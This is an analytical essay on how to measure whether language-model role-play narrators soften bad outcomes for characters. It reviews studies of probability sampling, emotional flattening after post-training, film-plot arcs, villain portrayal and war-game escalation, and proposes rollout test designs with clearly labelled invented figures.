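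Newer models have the same problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by asking them to choose one of two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they chose the more likely letter almost every time. One model, Qwen3.8, missed the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 points when it reasoned first.

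If a narrator behaves like this, the test result depends on whether the stated chance of failure is above or below 50%. At 60%, the character would fail nearly every leap and the narrator would look merciless, while at 40% the character would never fail and the same narrator would look soft.

This can't explain the 35 failures, because a narrator that always picked the likelier outcome would have produced nearly 100, but other habits could. Lovering and colleagues varied the numbers of purple and white marbles 100 times. Whenever the sentence mentioned purple first, GPT-4o-mini gave purple most of the probability, even when there were more white marbles. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" when each should have come up half the time. A narrator that leans towards the outcome its instructions mention first, or towards the word "succeeds", could produce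 35 failures whether or not failure would hurt the character.

Post-training makes these problems worse on average, which complicates comparisons with base models. Jang and colleagues tested three base models and their tuned versions on five target distributions. On average, 19% to 20% of the base models' answers would have had to change to match the targets, compared with 34% to 54% for the tuned versions. If a leap has a 40% chance of failure, a tuned narrator could therefore describe it failing much less often than its base model would, because the tuned narrator picks the more likely outcome more consistently.

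Earlier results in the transcript can also affect the next one. Foster had models make ten choices in a row while showing them their previous answers. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would produce that count in about 12. A narrator with this habit would seem fair over a whole session, but if the state were saved just after several failures, the next leap would probably succeed too often. It is therefore best to branch before the character has attempted anything else with stated odds.

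### A mirrored test

An experimenter can separate softening from poor sampling by running the scene with the odds reversed and the order of the outcomes swapped. The design below is a proposal that borrows from two of these studies. Jang and colleagues reversed the odds, and Lovering and colleagues varied both the numbers and the order of the options, but neither study had one outcome that was worse for a character.

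The scene has four versions. The leap fails six times in ten in two versions and four times in ten in the other two. Each pair has one version that mentions failure first (as in "fails six times in ten and succeeds four times in ten") and one that mentions success first. Everything else in the role-play state stays the same. The table gives invented failure counts for six narrators, based on 100 rollouts of each version.

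| Narrator's habit | 60% failure, failure first | 60% failure, success first | 40% failure, failure first | 40% failure, success first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the odds | 58 | 61 | 42 | 39 | 50 |
| Picks the likelier outcome | 99 | 98 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Picks the outcome mentioned first | 97 | 4 | 95 | 4 | 50 |
| Picks the mild outcome | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Follows the odds but shifts them towards success | 36 | 34 | 16 | 18 | 26 |
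| Favours both the likelier and the mild outcome | 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

The correct average failure rate is 50%, because two versions should fail 60% of the time and two 40%. Picking the likelier outcome leaves the average at 50%, since it adds about as many failures in the 60% versions as it removes in the 40% versions. Picking the outcome mentioned first also leaves the average at 50%. A preference for the mild outcome lowers the average because it removes failures in every version. With 400 rollouts in total, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 5 points, so averages of 2%, 26% and 30% are clear evidence of a lean towards success.

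The last row shows why running only one version is risky. At a 60% chance of failure, this narrator looks almost perfect because its bias toward the likelier outcome and its bias toward the mild one happen to cancel. The error appears only in the versions with a 40% chance of failure.

The test can still miss a weak preference for mild outcomes if the narrator strongly favours the likelier one. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini's preferences between words had no visible effect once the odds were even slightly unequal. Gemini chose the tracked words 75.5% of the time when they came first and had a 50% chance, but never chose them at 49%. A narrator that picks the likelier outcome might therefore score 99, 98, 2 and 1, yet let every leap succeed when the odds are even. Adding a pair of versions with a 50% chance of failure, again swapping the order of the outcomes, could reveal this preference.

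A low average could also reflect a bias toward the word "succeeds". To check this, the experimenter can add a scene in which success is bad for the character, such as a guard's spear throw with a stated six-in-ten chance of success. If the leap succeeds too often and the throw fails too often, the narrator is biased in the character's favour. If both succeed too often, the bias may be toward the word or toward whoever is acting.

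Players may not care which of the two faults a narrator has. If a game gives characters a better than even chance at most of what they attempt, a narrator that always picks the likelier outcome will almost never let them fail. Players would be right to call that narrator soft, but retraining it on grimmer stories might not fix the problem.

### Rolling the dice outside the model

A program can avoid the sampling problem by rolling the dice and giving the narrator the result, as CriticaLLM does in fights. For a leap that fails six times in ten, the program could roll a twenty-sided die and count 1 to 12 as a failure.

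Having the model imagine a roll isn't enough to match the stated odds. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose between A, at 70%, and B, at 30%. In 200 attempts, all the numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65. B required a number above 0.7, so none of them would have given B.

In one part of Foster's experiment, the prompt stated the probability of each letter and offered a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each model chose the named letter at the two probabilities closest to 40% and 60%. All the models reasoned before answering.

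| Model | Target 33.3%, no tool | Target 33.3%, with tool | Target 66.7%, no tool | Target 66.7%, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 40.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 36.7% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 37.5% | 100% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 31.0% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 37.3% | 100% | 66.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.8% | 31.9% | 98.8% | 67.3% |

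Across nine probabilities, the tool reduced the average error from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0 points. Even a perfect randomiser would have shown an error of 1.3–2.5 points with samples of this size, so the tool removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

The tool worked less well in the other part of the experiment, matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose one of two actions at the same time. One wins more by matching and the other by not matching, so a predictable player can lose to an opponent who learns the pattern. The prompt described the payoffs but didn't tell the models to randomise. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and came close to the ideal mix. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when all the matching prizes were equal, but in only 7% when one prize was larger than the others. Its average error in the game was 19.1 points with the tool available, slightly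 higher than the 18.5 points without it.

A narrator that can choose whether to roll dice might similarly skip the roll when one ending already seems right. It is safer for the program to roll whenever the rules call for it.

The program should also fix what each number means before it rolls. A 60% chance of failure can mean that 1 to 12 fails, or that 9 to 20 does. A narrator that chose between these rules after seeing the die could avoid failure on everything except 9 to 12, which could lower the failure rate to 20%. Some of Foster's models switched between equivalent rules. When the letters were equally likely, Gemma 4 used low numbers for the named letter in some decisions and high numbers in others. It still chose the named letter 48.5% of the time, so there is no sign that it switched rules to favor a particular letter.

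### Honouring a failed roll

Once the roll is part of the saved state, the correct failure rate for that state is either 0% or 100%, and the narrator's sampling of the odds no longer matters. If the die shows 7, the leap has failed, and rollouts test only whether the narrator depicts that failure in full or softens it.

Suppose that in 100 rollouts from this state (the figures are invented), the character falls and breaks a leg in 75, falls into a hay cart and climbs out unhurt in 15, and reaches the far roof anyway in 10. The last group plainly contradicts the roll. The hay cart landings break the rules if the rules require a failed leap to break a leg. If the rules require only that the leap fail, the narrator has followed them, though it has protected the character from the usual harm. When the scene states the consequence of failure as well as the odds, researchers can count both kinds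 of cushioning.

The experimenter can also save the same scene with a successful roll of 15 and count how often the character breaks a leg anyway, because a narrator that ignores dice out of carelessness should spoil successes as well as soften failures. If this never happens, the narrator departs from the dice only in the character's favour, and over many rolls the character would break a leg in 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of leaps instead of 60%. If it happens in 25 of 100 rollouts, the narrator errs equally often in both directions, and the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. This is close enough to 60% that a narrator that ignores a quarter of all rolls could look almost correct to an experimenter who counted only injuries.

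Foster's experiment provides some evidence that models follow a roll. In the task with stated probabilities, the models drew a number in about 16,000 decisions, and all but eight of their final choices fitted one of the two correct rules. But each choice was a single letter, and neither letter was better or worse for anyone. A narrator has to describe a fall, and may have several paragraphs to rescue the character. These results are therefore weak evidence that a narrator would let a failed roll hurt someone.

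### Scenes without stated odds

Most role-play scenes, including the guards scene, have no stated odds. An experimenter can add some, for example by writing that the guards stop nine in ten attackers, but this changes the role-play state. The narrator can then follow a number instead of having to infer the danger from the wounds, the spears and the lack of a weapon. A narrator could follow every stated probability exactly and still let the character easily get past the guards when the instructions contain no number.

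External dice leave a similar gap if the model sets the difficulty. In many tabletop games, the game master decides what number a player needs to roll. A model in that role could honour every roll and still protect the character by requiring at least a 3 when a 13 seems right for the scene. With a twenty-sided die, that would reduce the chance of failure from 60% to 10%, and a test of whether the model honours its rolls would not detect this.

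## What repeated continuations show about softening

When a scene has no stated odds, the experimenter needs another standard for how often it should end badly. Researchers have compared models with human writers, base models and other tuned models. This evidence on softening is indirect, because none of the studies described below counts how often a character dies, fails or is captured from one frozen state of an interactive role-play. They measure related things, such as the emotion in each sentence, the shape of a plot or the decisions in a war game, and their results do not all agree.

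### What each standard assumes

Suppose the guards harm the character in 69% of a narrator's rollouts. The table compares that rate with invented rates for four standards.

| Standard | Harsh outcomes from the same scene | The narrator, at 69%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Real unarmed attackers | 95% | softer |
| Writers of adventure fiction | 40% | harsher |
| The narrator's own base model | 75% | softer |
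| Another tuned narrator | 55% | harsher |

Human fiction follows dramatic convention rather than real-world risk. For example, a writer who kills the hero early needs another one to continue the story. A narrator that harms characters as often as novelists do could therefore still seem soft to a player who wants a dangerous game. Each published story also has only one ending, so published fiction can supply an average over many stories, but a human rate for the guards scene would require many people to continue that same scene.

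Comparing a tuned model with its own base model is the most direct test of whether post-training causes softening, because both learned from the same original text. The comparison assumes that both models receive the same scene and write readable stories. Even then, the base model's rate of harsh outcomes isn't necessarily the right one, since the model may have learned from novels that heroes survive.

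Comparing two tuned models helps a developer choose between them, but it can't show whether either is soft, because two equally lenient narrators would produce harsh outcomes at the same rate.

### Emotion at four stages of training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four training stages of one model with human writers. They cut each short story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had the model continue it five times from each cut. The rest of the original story served as the human continuation. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story, which recruited writers wrote in workshops from set prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish.

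The model was OLMo 32B, whose weights are available for each stage of training. The base model first learns to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check. Li and colleagues sampled from every stage at temperature 1.2 with top-p 0.95.

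A classifier then gave each sentence one emotion label. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear or nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
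| Sadness or loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The final model wrote less than half as much conflict as the human writers, and over 50% more neutral narration. Conflict fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, while surprise fell mainly at the preference stage. The gap between the final model and the human writers was about the same at all four cuts, including the one just before the ending.

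Conflict here means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so a plainly reported death could count as neutral and a minor quarrel as conflict. Fear, nervousness, sadness and loss, the emotions most closely connected with harm, together made up 21.2% of the final model's sentences and 16.6% of the human ones. A frightened character may still escape, so the higher share doesn't show that the final model was harsher, but it is a good reason not to interpret the drop in conflict as a drop in deaths.

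Li and colleagues also measured pacing. They represented the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and calculated the distance between neighbouring sentences. Human writers tended to dwell on one subject and then move abruptly to another. The final model's distances varied less, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) 22% below the human figure. Its average distance was slightly larger, so the model was not simply staying on the same subject. This measure would not distinguish a sudden death from other abrupt moves, such as a wedding or a jump of ten years.

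The five continuations from each cut are repeated rollouts, and Li and colleagues compared them with each other in one analysis. Among continuations of the same opening, the variance in style fell to 43% of the base model's level by the final stage. This result doesn't show whether the continuations also became more alike in how they ended.

Li and colleagues archived the continuations, so counting endings would not require generating new text. A judge with a rubric could read them and record how often the main character dies or fails. The continuations are well suited to this because the tuned models were instructed to write the story's conclusion.

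### The base model as a standard

The base model's 46.7% for conflict makes the later fall look enormous, but this high figure appears only for *The New Yorker*.

| Stories | Human | Base | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 20.0% | 46.6% | 7.7% |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2% | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| StoryStar | 9.9% | 9.7% | 5.2% |

For the other two collections, the base model wrote about as much conflict as the human writers, and the final model wrote about half as much. These comparisons are more convincing because the drop below the human level appears only after post-training.

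Broken text may explain some of the base model's excess on *The New Yorker*. Its continuations averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers. The program split sentences at a full stop followed by a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so it would have counted a stretch of badly punctuated text as one long sentence. Temperature 1.2 is also close to the 1.3 at which the output of several of La Rosa's models began to break down. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) excluded the base version of a smaller OLMo model because it did not write coherent stories. But broken text can't be the whole explanation, because the base model's sentences were also about two and a half times the human length for Tell Me a Story, where it showed little extra conflict.

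The prompts also differed, since the base model received only the story so far, while the tuned models were told to continue it in the same tone for a set number of words. To test the effect of this difference, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instructions as plain text. For *The New Yorker*, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the final model's 20.7%. The instructions therefore account for only a small part of the gap between the models.

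Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models to see whether the pattern extended beyond OLMo. Each cell below gives the combined percentage of conflict and surprise for human writers, the base model and the tuned model, in that order. The human figures vary because the researchers recalculated them for the stories used in each comparison.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
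|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0 / 79.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 19.5 | 23.2 / 33.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 / 67.6 / 38.9 | 25.4 / 43.8 / 29.1 | 22.6 / 30.0 / 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 / 68.4 / 35.3 | 25.4 / 58.4 / 55.9 | 22.6 / 57.2 / 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 / 55.1 / 32.8 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 27.9 | 22.6 / 46.9 / 24.9 |

Every tuned model scored below its base model, which is good evidence that post-training reduces these emotions. The comparison with human writers is much less consistent. For *The New Yorker*, the tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models scored within about two percentage points of the human level. For the other two collections, all three scored above it, and Llama scored more than twice as high. With human writers as the standard, only OLMo would count as milder.

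### How reliable the emotion labels are

To train the classifier, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 12,000 sentences of literary prose. Three people independently labelled 1,000 sentences, and their agreement with GPT-5.5 was κ = 0.68, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The appendix shows that this comparison checks GPT-5.5's labels, although the main text of *Narrative Flattening* presents it as a check of the classifier against people.

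The classifier agreed with GPT-5.5 on 65.9% of held-out sentences when choosing among four categories. It found 52% of the sentences GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict, and GPT-5.5 had given that label to 67% of the sentences the classifier marked as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that these errors affect human and model text equally and so can only make the gap look smaller. They support this with a simulation in which errors of the measured size roughly halved a gap of about 20 percentage points.

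That argument depends on the error rates being the same for both kinds of text. The test sentences came from literary prose, not the experiment's continuations, so the classifier's error rates on those continuations are unknown. If OLMo tends to express anger through strained politeness, the classifier could miss more conflict in its text than in human writing. A judge has the same problem if it recognises deaths that one narrator describes plainly but misses deaths that another only hints at. Having people label a few hundred sentences from each training stage would show how serious the problem is.

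Li and colleagues also recalculated the results using the classifier's full probabilities instead of its top label. The combined share of conflict and surprise for *The New Yorker* was then 41.1% for human writers and 24.2% for the final model. The gap narrowed from about 20 points to 17, so it appears with both scoring methods.

### Film plots that end badly

An older study comes closer to counting bad endings. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected synopses of 819 recent films from Wikipedia. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, title and opening situation, with the names changed, and had it write its own synopsis. People with training in English or experience of story analysis then classified 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses by the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes.

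| Story arc | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags (a gradual fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (a fall, a rise and a final fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches (a gradual rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

Two arcs that end badly made up 23.9% of the human plots and 3.0% of GPT-4's. If the 440 synopses were split about evenly between the two sources, the 21-point gap is nearly seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. These figures exclude a third unhappy arc, Icarus, in which a rise leads to a sharp fall, so they probably understate how often the human plots ended badly. GPT-4 also tended to place the major setback and the climax too early, and Tian and colleagues noticed that it often resolved them quickly.

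This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 avoided unhappy endings when it summarised a film, but it is dated because the model is from 2023. Tian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possible cause. They did not test a base model, so the comparison cannot separate that explanation from others, such as GPT-4 having learned from summaries of popular films that most of them end well.

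GPT-4 wrote one synopsis per film, so the study can estimate the average rate of bad endings across films but not how much that rate differs between premises. If a few tragic premises account for nearly all the bad endings, a game designer could get darker endings just by writing darker premises.

Writing a synopsis is also a different task from role-play. A model writing a film synopsis plans the whole plot at once, and no user is playing any of the characters. In role-play, the model narrates one move at a time, in reply to a player whose character might die.

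### Plots that keep coming back

One example in *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) is very close to an outcome count. The researchers gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's *Give It Up* and sampled 100 continuations at temperature 1. In Kafka's story, a man who is lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the 100 continuations resembled that ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and in some others he walked with the man to show him the way.

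None of the 100 draws had such an ending, so the exact 95% interval for its probability is 0% to 3.6%. Whether this counts as softening depends on the standard. GPT-4's endings were far too kind to the lost man by Kafka's standard, but probably about right for real life, where most police officers will give directions to the station. Kafka's single ending also doesn't show how often other writers would have had the policeman refuse.

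Xu and colleagues went on to measure how predictable each part of a story is. They divided 100 stories into about 3,700 short segments, cut the stories at successive points, and generated alternative continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then judged whether the plot of a given segment, or something similar, appeared in each continuation. If *p*ᵢ,ⱼ is the share of continuations from cut *j* that contain the plot of segment *i*, the segment's uniqueness score is

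*SG*ᵢ = −Σ λʲ log *p*ᵢ,ⱼ / Σ λʲ

where the sums run over all cuts before the segment and λ is a number below 1. A segment that turns up in most continuations gets a low score. Early cuts have more weight, because a plot element that the model produces with little of the story to go on is especially predictable.

Suppose a story has two cuts before the guards capture the character, and λ is 0.5. If 20% of continuations from the first cut and 50% from the second include a capture, the score is (0.5 × 1.61 + 0.25 × 0.69)/0.75, or about 1.3. If nearly every continuation from both cuts included a capture, the score would be close to 0.

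Stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often repeated the same elements, sometimes across both models' continuations, but rarely reproduced the plots of human stories. This is good evidence that the models tended towards certain plots, but it does not show that those plots were gentle. The procedure would measure outcomes if the judge applied a rubric for harm instead of answering a question about similar plots.

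Newer models also repeat themselves. Thennal D K and Hatzel had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each write two stories for 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. A program compared the stories' themes, actions and outcomes to pick which of two candidates was closer to a reference story. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the program picked it 80% to 90% of the time for nearly all of the larger models. The corresponding figure for human writers was 31%. The program agreed with human judgments on 82% of a test set.

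Outcomes were one of three elements in this comparison. Thennal D K and Hatzel did not score them separately or count bad endings. Similarity, like entropy, measures how varied the outcomes are, not how harsh they are.

In tests of three tuned versions of a small OLMo model, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made the output noticeably more varied only for the version after supervised fine-tuning. The versions with later training barely changed, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of them. If story outcomes behave the same way, a higher temperature may bring back few of the harsh endings missing from a preference-tuned narrator.

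### Villains who shout and strangers who agree

A narrator also has to play the people who threaten the character. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models portray fictional characters at four moral levels, with 200 characters at each. A language model deducted points for each inconsistency between the portrayal and the character's description. Average scores across the models were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

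Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Their evidence is mostly circumstantial, because they compared finished chat models rather than base and tuned versions of the same model. Their figures for individual traits also don't fit this explanation neatly. Among the villains, those described as loyal received larger average penalties (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33). If a conflict with safety training were the main problem, we would expect cruelty to draw larger penalties than loyalty.

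How the portrayals failed is more informative about softening. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults, and the king threatened to send her back in pieces. The judge objected that both characters had lost their cunning. Yi and colleagues report that models commonly fail this way, replacing manipulation with open aggression. Such a model might turn a subtle, treacherous captain of the guards into a violent one, which could make the scene harsher for the character.

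Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models play groups of people in chatrooms and compared their messages with records of human chats. The models' messages were more positive in sentiment and more similar to one another.

Bian and colleagues also found that datasets used for preference training favour emotionally positive responses, which fits the explanation that post-training makes models agreeable. But they traced another distortion, the overrepresentation of professionals, to ordinary text. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers but between 26.6% and 62.2% of the characters the models invented. In a large collection of books, 52.2% of mentions of occupations refer to professionals. Training on books alone could therefore give a model an unrealistic picture of what jobs people have, and perhaps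 of how often they survive a fight.

Neither study shows how often a character comes to harm. One averages villain scores over characters, and the other averages chatroom results over many topics and roles, so neither gives a distribution of outcomes from one saved state.

### War games, where models escalate

War-game studies have often found that models choose harsh actions when they play national leaders in a crisis, which suggests that they don't avoid harsh events in general. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites two such studies from 2024. Rivera and others found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and others found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

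Payne's own experiment cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from total surrender to a full nuclear launch. The models saw descriptions of these actions but no numbers ranking them by severity.

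Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Counting each game as one observation, zero in 21 gives an exact 95% interval of 0% to 16%, so the result is consistent with a model backing down in as many as one game in six. Payne also reports that 18 of the 21 games (86%, Wilson interval 65% to 95%) ended in a knockout instead of a decision on the final balance.

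Both intervals treat the games as independent draws from the same conditions, but the 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings of models. They are closer to single rollouts from many different states than to repeated rollouts from one. Their results give a rough average over this particular set of crises.

The rules also raised the count of violent moves. On each turn, there was a small probability that the program would replace a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident or a misunderstanding. Only the model whose action had changed knew that it was an accident. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 choices in total. If the chance of an accident were 5% per choice (an invented figure), 81% of games would contain at least one. The opponent might then retaliate against a move nobody had chosen, and the count would include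 both the accident and the reply.

### Genre, role or the menu of actions

The difference between mild stories and aggressive war games has several possible explanations, and the existing studies cannot separate them because they changed many things at once.

The model's role probably matters. In a war game, the model plays a leader who wants to win, and the opponent is another program. As a narrator, it decides what happens to the player's character, and post-training may have taught it to please the player. If so, a model could readily launch missiles in a war game and still rescue the player's character in a story. The shouting villains also fit this explanation, since they suggest that models have little difficulty with aggression itself. But no study here compares harm to a player's character with harm to anyone else.

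A list of actions may also encourage escalation. A model choosing from a list that includes several kinds of nuclear strike doesn't have to think of one itself, and may treat every item as reasonable. In open text, the same model could invent a ceasefire or a secret telephone call. Shrivastava and colleagues had models respond to a military crisis without a list, but they measured how much the responses differed from one another, not how aggressive they were.

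Genre and the details of the situation could matter as much. A thriller is dull if its nuclear crisis ends quietly, so models may have learned from fiction to escalate such scenes, and to save the heroes of adventure stories. Payne's results show that a single detail, such as a deadline, can strongly affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three that had a deadline. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant certain defeat. These results are imprecise because there were so few games, but they make it hard to describe a model as simply soft or harsh.

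Repeated rollouts could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The design proposed below is based on the guards scene, in which the captain decides how to respond to the charge.

| Version | The model's task | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrate the response to the player's charge | None |
| 2 | Narrate the same charge by a character whom no player controls | No player can lose a character |
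| 3 | Play only the captain and give orders in open text | The model acts instead of narrating |
| 4 | Play the captain and choose an order from a list | The model has a menu |

In every version, the judge would record whether the captain orders the guards to kill or seize the character. Harm itself would not work as the outcome, because in versions 3 and 4 the model writes the captain's order but not whether it succeeds. As with an anchor scene, 200 rollouts of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points.

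If attacks became much more common between versions 1 and 2, the narrator would seem to be protecting the player's character specifically. A jump between versions 3 and 4 would suggest that the menu affects how often attacks occur. Testing the effect of genre is harder, because turning six guards at a gate into a border incident between two states changes the facts of the scene as well as its style. That comparison would need many pairs of scenes with similar dangers, so that the quirks of any one pair have less effect on the result.
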